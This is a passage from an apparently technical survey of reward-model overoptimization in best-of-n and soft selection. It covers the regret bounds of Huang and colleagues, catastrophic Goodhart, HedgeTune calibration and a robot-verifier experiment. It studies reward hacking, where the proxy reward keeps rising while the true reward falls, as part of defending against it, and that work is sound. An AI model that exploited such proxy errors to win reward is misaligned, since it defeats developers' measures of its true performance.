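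Huang and colleagues measure regret, which is how far a rule's true reward falls short of some better distribution that the developer would like to match. Write C for that distribution's mean squared density ratio. If the base model answers a question correctly 5% of the time and the better distribution gives only its correct answers, C is 20. Write R for the highest possible reward. Once n is large enough compared with C, the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

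R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √n · ε.

The first term falls as n grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The second term rises because a larger batch is also more likely to contain a bad response that the reward model overrates. A developer who uses best-of-n can control both terms only by changing n.

With the best choice of n, the bound on best-of-n's regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, while the best possible guarantee for any method shrinks in proportion to ε. Cutting the reward model's error to an eighth would therefore cut the bound for best-of-n only to about a quarter. A better proof couldn't improve this rate, because for any n, Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which best-of-n has a regret of at least about ε^(2/3). They also construct problems on which its regret grows with √n.

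Best-of-n improves if the better distribution makes no response more than M times as likely as the base model does. The first term then falls exponentially once n exceeds M, and a well-chosen n brings the regret close to √M · ε. In the 5% example, M is 20, the same as C, so best-of-n is nearly optimal. It does worse when the better distribution puts much more weight on a few rare responses than the base model does.

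### Linear weights from a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues' solution is to penalise the quantity that appears in the error bound. They choose the distribution that maximises

expected proxy reward − (c/2) · (mean squared density ratio − 1),

where c is the price of moving away from the base model. The penalty is half the usual chi-squared divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives

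density ratio = (r − λ)/c where r is above λ, and 0 elsewhere,

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the linear rule. On percentile scores, c = 0.18 gives the version over the top 60% that has a mean percentile of 0.8.

The regret bound takes three steps. Write D for the linear rule's own mean squared ratio.

1. The reward model may underrate the better distribution, by at most √C · ε.
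2. The linear rule maximises the objective, so the better distribution's proxy reward can exceed its own by at most (c/2) · (C − D).
3. The reward model may overrate the linear rule's responses, by at most √D · ε, which is never more than (c/2) · D + ε²/(2c).

Adding these up cancels D and leaves

regret ≤ √C · ε + c·C/2 + ε²/(2c).

When c = ε/√C, the regret bound is 2√C · ε, which matches the best possible rate and doesn't depend on the number of samples, n. In practice, n must be large enough to approximate the rule, but beyond that point more samples can't push the regret above the bound. The developer can tune c for accuracy and choose n to fit the computing budget, though the ideal c depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

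The argument fails for a KL penalty because the penalty no longer cancels D in the third step. A distribution can have a modest KL divergence but a very large mean squared ratio. Suppose that one response has a base probability of one in a million and wrongly scores 1, while all the others score 0. This barely affects the average error (ε = 0.001), but the tilted distribution at T = 0.086 still gives the response a probability of 10%. The KL divergence from the base distribution is only about 1.1 nats, while the mean squared ratio is about 10,000. With the same penalty coefficient, c = 0.086, the linear rule returns the response about once in 80,000 times.

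Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, on some problems, no temperature lets the tilted distribution match the linear rule's guarantee. Soft best-of-n is less exposed to reward-model error than the full tilted distribution because it can make a response at most n times as likely as the base model does. A model trained with a KL penalty has no such cap. With 64 samples, soft best-of-n would return the bad response at most 64 times in a million.

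Sampling also takes fewer attempts with the linear rule. Huang and colleagues first use a batch of samples to estimate λ, then accept each sample with probability proportional to its weight. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and c is 0.1, the largest density ratio is at most 11, so a few dozen attempts are usually enough. For a tilt with T = 0.1, the largest ratio can reach about 22,000.

### The GSM8K experiment

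Huang and colleagues tested the linear rule on GSM8K with several small language models. They generated about 20,000 responses per problem and resampled from these to simulate different batch sizes. With OASST, the weakest of the four reward models they tried, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while its proxy reward kept rising. With a tuned c, the accuracy of the linear rule kept rising with n, and its proxy reward levelled off.

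The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | Size | Best-of-n (%) | Linear rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With OASST, the linear rule avoided the loss but gained almost nothing over the base model. With the two largest reward models, the two rules did about equally well. The comparison also favours the linear rule, because Huang and colleagues chose its best c but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. A smaller n would have avoided at least part of the loss. They suggest that best-of-n is nearly optimal in theory when answers are simply right or wrong, and that the difference might be larger on tasks with graded quality, such as the correctness of a whole proof.

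### Heavy-tailed error

The bounds above depend on an average error or a limited range of rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors that can be extremely large. It models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and distinguishes light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones. The probability of a large error falls at least exponentially with its size if the error is light-tailed, as with a normal distribution, while extreme values are much more common if it is heavy-tailed.

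If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average proxy reward with as little KL divergence from the base model as desired. Suppose the base model gives a response scoring above t with probability 1/t². A new model could give such responses with probability 10/t and otherwise behave like the base model, which adds at least about 10 to the average score. For t = 1,000, it gives them 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.08 nats. For t = 100,000, it gives them once in 10,000 responses, and the KL divergence is 0.0013 nats. Because the model has hardly changed, its true reward has hardly changed either, even though its average proxy reward is still at least about 10 higher.

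A KL penalty therefore can't guarantee a good result when errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that models that fail this way exist, but not that training will find them. They think ordinary training would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence.

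The result is the opposite when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the tilted distribution's average true reward grows without limit as T falls to zero.

The same division applies to filters. A response can pass a high threshold because it is very good or because the reward model greatly overestimates it. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, responses eventually pass mainly because of error, and their average true reward returns to the base model's level. If the error's tail is light enough, the average true reward of the responses that pass grows without limit.

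Replacing scores with percentiles removes the first problem, because no response can then have an enormous score. It doesn't remove the second, because a filter keeps the same responses whether it uses scores or percentiles. Best-of-n with a very large n has a similar problem, since its winner almost always has an extreme score. The quantilizer guarantee still holds, but it weakens as the filter becomes more selective, because 1/α grows.

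Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one raised the score from 0.33 to 2.24, but it was so unlikely under Llama that using it just 1% of the time would cost 13 nats. The average score would rise by only about 0.02, far less than ordinary selection could achieve for the same divergence. (The paper prints 0.026, but its own figures give 0.019.)

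This is moderate evidence that those two models had light-tailed errors. It doesn't show that the errors were independent of response quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate that assumption. With length bias, for example, the error depends on the same features of a response as its quality does. Light tails alone therefore don't rule out the kind of overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

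### When soft best-of-n has the better bound

Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of soft best-of-n itself, for percentile scores. Regret here is the shortfall from always giving a response with the highest true reward. Write A for the probability that the base model gives such a response, and B for the probability that it gives one with the highest proxy reward. The bound is

√E · (1/√A + 1/√B) + √(2·log(1 + (1/B − 1)/n)) + T·log(1/A),

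where E = T · log(average of exp(squared error/T)) under the base model. E is close to the mean squared error when T is large and approaches the largest squared error as T falls to zero. The middle term falls as n grows. The last term is the price of softness, because a soft rule doesn't always take the best response in its batch.

For best-of-n, the last term disappears and E becomes the largest squared error. The soft rule has the better bound when its smaller E lowers the bound by more than T·log(1/A). Suppose n is very large, A and B are both 1/4, and the reward model is wrong by 0.2 on 1% of responses and correct on the rest. At T = 0.05, the bound is 0.17 for the soft rule and 0.8 for best-of-n. If the reward model were always correct, the bound would be 0.07 for the soft rule and 0 for best-of-n, so best-of-n would be the better choice.

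These are upper bounds on regret, so a rule with a smaller bound doesn't necessarily perform better. They are also very loose for long answers. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, 1/√A is 1,000. Regret can't exceed 1, so even with B close to 1, the bound for best-of-n is useful only if the reward model is never wrong by more than about 0.001.

Aminian and colleagues also tested both rules on prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. A small model, OLMo-2 1B, generated up to 256 responses per prompt, and another language model judged how harmless the selected response was. The strong reward model was ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, and the weak one was Beaver, with 7 billion.

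With the strong reward model, harmlessness rose well above the base model's level as n increased. With the weak one, best-of-n got worse at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline. The effect was small, since all average scores with the weak reward model stayed within a few hundredths of 0.5. The test varied T at each n, so it supports softening when n is fixed, but it doesn't show that soft best-of-n beats ordinary best-of-n with a smaller, well-chosen n.

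### Regularised best-of-n as worst-case optimization

Another line of work defends KL-based weights by treating the penalty as protection against an adversary. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, apply a known result from reinforcement learning to language models. Suppose that an adversary may subtract an amount Δ from each response's score, subject to the limit

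average of exp(Δ/T) under the base model ≤ 1.

For any distribution q, the adversary can lower the expected score by at most T · KL(q, base), which it does by subtracting T·log(density ratio) from each response's score. Maximising the worst-case expected score is therefore the same as maximising the expected score minus this KL penalty, and the solution is the tilted distribution.

This is consistent with the earlier calculations because each rule protects best against a different kind of error. The tilt protects best against errors that satisfy the exponential limit, the linear rule against errors with a limited mean square, and the filter against costs with a limited average. The theorem gives no reason to think that a real reward model's errors satisfy the exponential limit, and Ichihara and colleagues didn't check whether their reward model's errors did.

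One study tested several kinds of regularised best-of-n, which subtract a penalty from each response's score before selection. Mistral 7B generated 128 responses to each prompt. Each of five reward models was used in turn as the proxy, and the scores of a sixth, Eurus-RM-7B, were treated as the true reward. The size of each penalty was tuned on separate prompts.

The version that draws from a KL-regularised distribution beat best-of-n on only 5% to 28% of prompts in AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, depending on the proxy. With three of the five proxies, it did worse than picking a response at random.

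Tuned soft best-of-n shouldn't do this badly, because it matches best-of-n at a low enough temperature. But the KL version often did best at 20, the highest temperature tested, and Ichihara and colleagues suggest that an even higher one might work better. A likely explanation is that their formula weights each sampled response by its base probability, which sampling already accounts for. An inverted temperature in the code could also explain why high values did best. In either case, the result is weak evidence against soft best-of-n.

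Two other penalties did better. The first, based on the Wasserstein distance, lowers a response's score if its meaning, as measured by text embeddings, is far from that of the other samples. The second subtracts a constant divided by the response's length, which penalises short answers. The table shows how often each method beat best-of-n on prompts that test harmlessness, with ties counting as half a win. The second column is the rank correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

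| Proxy reward model | Correlation | Random choice (%) | Wasserstein penalty (%) | Length penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 62.2 | 54.8 |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3 | 57.1 | 54.2 |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7 | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1 | 49.9 | 51.6 |

The Wasserstein penalty helped most where the proxy was almost useless. With SHP-Large, a random response beat the best-of-n choice slightly more often than not, so any method that relied less on the proxy had an advantage. With the most accurate proxy, the penalty made no difference. The length penalty gave small gains with four of the five proxies, but this may be because the model that supplied the true reward scores longer answers higher.

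## Choosing how strongly to select

Every selection rule has a setting that controls its strength, such as n, T or a cut-off. Since the proxy reward can keep rising after the true reward has peaked, a developer needs some measurements of the true reward to find the peak. The search is much easier if there is only one peak, because the developer can stop as soon as the true reward starts to fall.

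### One turning point

Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem to this effect. As selection gets stronger, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem has three conditions:

- Stronger settings favour higher proxy scores. For any two settings, the ratio of a response's probability under the stronger one to its probability under the weaker one rises with its percentile.
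- A slight increase in strength changes the log-probability of a response by an amount that also rises with its percentile.
- The true reward is bounded and never negative.

Best-of-n meets the first two conditions. For instance, going from n = 4 to n = 8 multiplies a response's density by 2u⁴, which rises with the percentile u. Best-of-Poisson, which draws n at random, also meets both conditions. Khalaf and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't extend to soft best-of-n.

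The third condition is too weak. Suppose responses at percentile u have an average true reward of u − u⁵ + 0.5u⁵⁰. This curve peaks near the 67th percentile, dips near the 96th and rises again at the top. That could happen if the reward model ranks many decent answers too high but ranks the best ones correctly. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward is 0.40 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 23 and then climbs towards 0.5. A developer who stopped at the first fall would choose n = 3, although any n above about 155 does better. The published proof fails in such cases because it applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with the strength of selection.

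The theorem does hold for best-of-n if the true reward itself turns at most once as the percentile rises. Write r(u) for the average true reward at percentile u, and r′(u) for its slope. The winner falls below u with probability u^n, so integration by parts gives

expected true reward = r(1) − ∫ r′(u) · u^n du,

and differentiating with respect to n gives

marginal gain = ∫ r′(u) · u^n · log(1/u) du.

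Suppose the slope is positive below some percentile c and negative above it. Dividing the marginal gain by c^n keeps its sign and turns the factor u^n into (u/c)^n. As n grows, this factor shrinks where the slope is positive and grows where the slope is negative, so the marginal gain can change sign at most once, from positive to negative.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes by what happens to the true reward at the two ends of the proxy's range.

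| Effect of stronger selection | True reward at the lowest percentiles | True reward at the highest percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises | Rises |
| Rise, then fall ("reward hacking") | Rises | Falls |
| Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls |

The table is only a guide, because n starts at 1, where the marginal gain depends on the whole curve. For example, a true reward of 1 − (u − 0.1)² peaks at the 10th percentile. The ends of this curve match the second row, but the expected true reward falls from the first extra sample onwards.

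### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues use the single turning point in HedgeTune, a procedure for setting n, T or the Poisson parameter μ:

1. Sample responses from the base model, and record a proxy score and a true score for each.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile.
3. For a trial setting, estimate how much the expected true reward would change if selection became slightly stronger.
4. Adjust the setting until this marginal gain is zero, using a standard root-finding method such as bisection. For best-of-n, round the answer to a whole number.

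For best-of-n, the marginal gain in step 3 equals the average of

true reward × (1/n + log u)

over the selected responses. The factor in brackets is positive above the percentile exp(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 12 the dividing line is the 92nd percentile, so raising n slightly takes probability from responses below that point and gives it to those above.

An example from the same paper has an exact solution. The true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), reaches its maximum of 1 at the 92nd percentile, and falls to zero at the top. The expected true reward under best-of-n is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5. The whole numbers 12 and 13 tie, with an expected true reward of 0.68, compared with 0.19 for the base model and 0.32 for best-of-80. Any n from 8 to 19 gives an expected true reward within 5% of the maximum, so a rough calibration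 would be good enough.

For soft best-of-n, the developer fixes n and tunes T. Within a batch, a slightly lower T raises the expected true reward if the true reward and the proxy percentile have a positive covariance under the current selection probabilities, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. HedgeTune averages this covariance over many simulated batches and looks for the T at which it reaches zero. (The main text of the paper prints the covariance over all selected responses together, but the derivation in the appendix gives the average covariance within a batch, which is the correct condition.)

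Suppose the batch of four responses from the earlier examples, with estimated percentiles of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, has true scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The reward model then overrates the response it scores highest.

| T | Probability of the top-scored response | Expected true score | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.021 |
| 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.008 |

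At T = 0.29, the selection probabilities are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. The expected true score is 0.60, compared with 0.55 for a random choice and 0.50 for best-of-4. At this temperature, a response's proxy percentile no longer predicts whether its true score is above or below the average of the draw, so following the proxy more closely would not raise the expected true score.

The condition that the marginal gain is zero holds at minima of the true reward as well as maxima. If the true reward first falls and then rises as selection gets stronger, the solution is the worst setting. A developer should therefore also compare the solution with the base model and with the strongest selection available.

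### Planted errors and noisy labels

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method with errors they planted in the proxy reward. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a Pythia model of 1.4 billion parameters and treated a reward model's score as the true reward. The proxy was identical except among the best summaries, where they reversed the order so that better summaries scored lower. The reversed portion ranged from the top 5% to the top 20%.

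The true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased. The comparison measured the probability that the selected summary's true reward exceeded a random summary's by at least 10%. Once n reached about 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned T improved this probability by about 10% over best-of-n, even with errors in only the top 5%. Both methods used the same n, so the result doesn't show that soft selection beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. The comparison also covers only one prompt, with an error that the experimenters designed.

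The second experiment used errors that arose in training. A Pythia model generated 12,600 responses to each prompt, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues trained much smaller proxies of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's comparisons. In half the settings, they mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They trained each version four times and tested the proxies on 800 prompts.

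Overoptimization was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. Where the true reward rose and then fell, best-of-n with a tuned n reached the peak. Soft best-of-n with a suitable T reached the same peak and then stayed almost level as n grew, so the developer can keep a large batch without losing true reward, although the extra samples bring little benefit. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, it was best not to select. In a few runs the true reward was flat or falling at first and rose only at large n.

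In a 2025 presentation, Khalaf and colleagues reported that tuning also reduced overoptimization on MMLU Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult questions with checkable answers. These tests used reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### The need for true scores

Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge the need for true scores as a main limitation, since a developer who had them wouldn't need a proxy. They reply that the scores are needed only once, for a small set of responses that also have proxy scores. This set is enough to choose the setting, which then applies to every later request with no extra computation. The true scores can come from a stronger reward model that would take too much compute to run on every sample, or from a language model used as a judge. A developer who has only preference data can try several settings and see which works best.

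The reply is convincing for tasks such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check against known solutions but those solutions are available only for the calibration problems. It is weaker when a judge supplies the scores, because the judge is another proxy. If the judge and the reward model both give long answers higher scores, calibration won't detect the problem. A setting can also become outdated when the prompts, the base model or the reward model change.

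### A test on robots

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested soft selection on simulated robots in November 2026. At each decision, the base model used camera images and an instruction to propose up to 75 short sequences of actions. A verifier simulated each sequence and scored it for progress and safety. The robot then followed the selected sequence for five control steps before choosing again.

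The tests covered 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten attempts at each of the 60 cases. Khattar and colleagues put errors only into the verifier. One version added random noise of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

With a perfect verifier, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the share of attempts completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut safety violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With a faulty verifier, the average improvement was smaller, with 47.0% safe completions and 9.1% violations. More candidates made results worse only in some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks involving human safety, with the arm modelled as too responsive, safe completions fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group after seeing the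 results, but the fall remained when they increased the number of attempts per case from 10 to 18.

A safety filter didn't solve the problem. One analysis restricted selection to actions that the verifier predicted to be safe. With position noise, the number of decisions that selected an unsafe action still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75, because the larger batches contained more actions whose danger the verifier missed.

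Softer selection helped somewhat. The table compares best-of-75 with soft best-of-75, where T is expressed as a multiple of the typical spread of scores within a batch.

| Verifier error | Best-of-75: safe completions (%) | Best-of-75: violations (%) | T | Soft: safe completions (%) | Soft: violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 44.5 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 45.8 | 8.2 |
| Arm too weak | 48.7 | 7.8 | 0.06 | 53.0 | 5.2 |
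| Arm too strong | 47.8 | 9.5 | 0.125 | 52.2 | 7.2 |

No single temperature was best on both measures for every kind of error, and most of the gain disappeared at T = 2. The evidence for each row is modest. With 600 attempts per setting, a difference of 4.4 points is only about one and a half standard errors, and the rows show the most favourable of four temperatures tested on the same tasks. However, the improvements are all in the same direction.

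Two of the softened faulty verifiers also had more safe completions than best-of-75 with the perfect verifier, though with more violations. This may be chance, or it may be because even the perfect verifier checks only five steps ahead, so its top choice isn't always best for the whole task.

### Calibrating several scores at once

HedgeTune sets the strength of a single reward model. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend the idea to several models, including the base model itself. Their method, the sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), gives each candidate a total score of

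w₁ · s₁ + w₂ · s₂ + … − s₁,

where each s is either a reward model's score or the log-probability that a language model assigns to the response. The first, s₁, belongs to the base model. The formula subtracts it once because sampling from the base model has already counted it. Soft best-of-n then draws a candidate with probability proportional to the exponential of this total. With one reward model and w₁ fixed at 1, this is ordinary soft best-of-n with T = 1/w₂.

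The developer finds the weights using a few hundred prompts with true scores. Every weight starts at 1, and gradient ascent adjusts the weights to raise the average true reward that soft selection would obtain from the stored candidates. Wang and colleagues explain that a weight may become negative, in which case a high score from that model counts against a candidate.

Wang and colleagues tested this on science questions with up to five answer options, using 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for testing. They simulated a reward model whose accuracy they could set. The base model alone got 63.4% right. When they allowed only non-negative weights, performance fell back towards the base model's as the reward model got worse. When they allowed negative weights, accuracy rose again once the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, because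 its choice then helped to rule out an answer.

A second test used 200 GSM8K problems for calibration and 1,119 for testing. One small language model generated up to 200 answers, and four models scored them by average log-probability per token. The table gives accuracy averaged over batches of 20 to 200. "Best single rule" means the most accurate best-of-n baseline, which used either one model's score or the plain sum of all four.

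| Model generating answers | One sample (%) | Best single rule (%) | SLOP, soft draw (%) | SLOP, top score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Calibration beat the best single rule for the three weaker models, but soft selection didn't help. Taking the answer with the top calibrated score was more accurate than drawing one at random in every row. Much of the gain probably comes from letting a stronger model judge a weaker one's answers. For Gemma's answers, the calibrated weight was 33.9 on Phi and about zero on Gemma itself.

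Adding models helps most if they make different mistakes. In a simplified calculation, Wang and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers, where each model's log-odds for the right answer are normally distributed. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation 2, one model is right 69% of the time and four independent models together are right 84% of the time. If the correlation between models is 0.5, four together are right 74% of the time, and adding more can't raise that above 76%.

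### Where calibration failed

Khattar and colleagues applied this calibration to the robot verifier's two scores, safety and progress, which normally had equal weight. With calibration and 75 candidates, 43 of 50 attempts in the human-safety group described above ended safely, compared with 34 for soft selection with equal weights. Results across all the tasks were mixed.

| Verifier error | Safe completions, equal weights (%) | Safe completions, calibrated (%) | Violations, equal weights (%) | Violations, calibrated (%) |
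|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 45.5 | 47.7 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Arm too weak | 54.2 | 48.8 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Arm too strong | 52.3 | 53.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

The setup suggests several reasons. For the two arm errors, the calibration data came from only three cases, so the weights may not have suited the other 57, which the results cover. For position noise, the calibration used all 60 test cases, yet it reduced the weight on safety to zero and violations rose. The "true" score it targeted was the average short-term score in an accurate simulation, which is only a proxy for the share of tasks completed safely. Khattar and colleagues also multiplied the fitted weights by 16 before using them, so the robot selected more sharply than it had in calibration.

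### Setting the strength of training

A developer who uses best-of-n to answer prompts can change n at any time, but changing the strength of selection used in training means training the model again. The three precautions below are proposals based on the formulas for weighted training and selection. The experiments above don't test them, because those experiments tuned selection among finished responses.

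The first is to estimate the result before training, using held-out true scores. If a model fits its weighted data exactly, its expected true reward is the weighted average of the true scores. A developer can therefore label some base-model responses once and compare many temperatures and cut-offs on paper. For the four responses with true scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the estimates are:

| Training data | Expected true score | Effective sample size |
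|---|---|---|
| All four, equal weights | 0.55 | 4 |
| All four, exponential weights at T = 0.5 | 0.62 | 3.0 |
| All four, exponential weights at T = 0.25 | 0.61 | 2.1 |
| Top three | 0.67 | 3 |
| Top two | 0.70 | 2 |
| Top one | 0.50 | 1 |

Raising a filter's cut-off helps as long as the responses it removes have a lower average true score than those that remain, and the marginal gain is zero when the two averages are equal. Here, dropping the response with a true score of 0.2 helps, and so does dropping the one with 0.6, because the remaining two average 0.70, but dropping the one with 0.9 does harm. By the same reasoning as for best-of-n, there is only one peak if the true reward changes direction at most once as the percentile rises.

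These estimates are noisy. With right-or-wrong scores and an effective sample size of 250, the standard error is about three percentage points. Real models also don't fit their data exactly, so the developer still has to check the trained model on prompts with true scores. If the developer uses those prompts to choose among many settings, the chosen setting's score will tend to be too high, for the same reason that best-of-n favours overrated responses, so the final measurement needs separate prompts.

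The second precaution, a floor on the effective sample size, doesn't require true scores. In a large set of samples, if the effective sample size is at least a quarter of the data, the mean squared density ratio is at most 4. By the error bound in the previous section, the average error after selection is then at most twice ε, the root-mean-square error on the base model's responses. On percentile scores, a floor of one quarter rules out T below about 0.125 and filters that keep less than the top 25%.

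The floor limits the damage from errors that are small on average, but it doesn't detect whether the highest scores are wrong. If the top 1% of responses are all bad, a filter that keeps the top 25% leaves a training set that is 4% bad. A floor in each round also doesn't limit the total selection across rounds. Keeping the top quarter three times leaves the top 1/64 of the original distribution and raises the limit on the average error from 2ε after one round to 8ε.

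The third precaution is to stop before the last threshold. ReST raises its cut-off in steps and trains a model at each one. A developer can save each model, measure its true reward on held-out prompts and keep the best, even if the proxy reward is still rising. These checks matter because, as described earlier, a second round of sampling lowered the human ratings of ReST's translations and the accuracy of ReST-EM's programs on new problems, although the proxy reward and the training accuracy kept rising. Both results concern extra rounds of sampling, so applying them to thresholds within a round is an inference. The true reward could also recover after its first fall, because the single-peak theorem applies to the selected distribution, which a trained model only approximates. Training at one or two more thresholds after the first fall, then returning to the best saved model, would guard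 against stopping too early.
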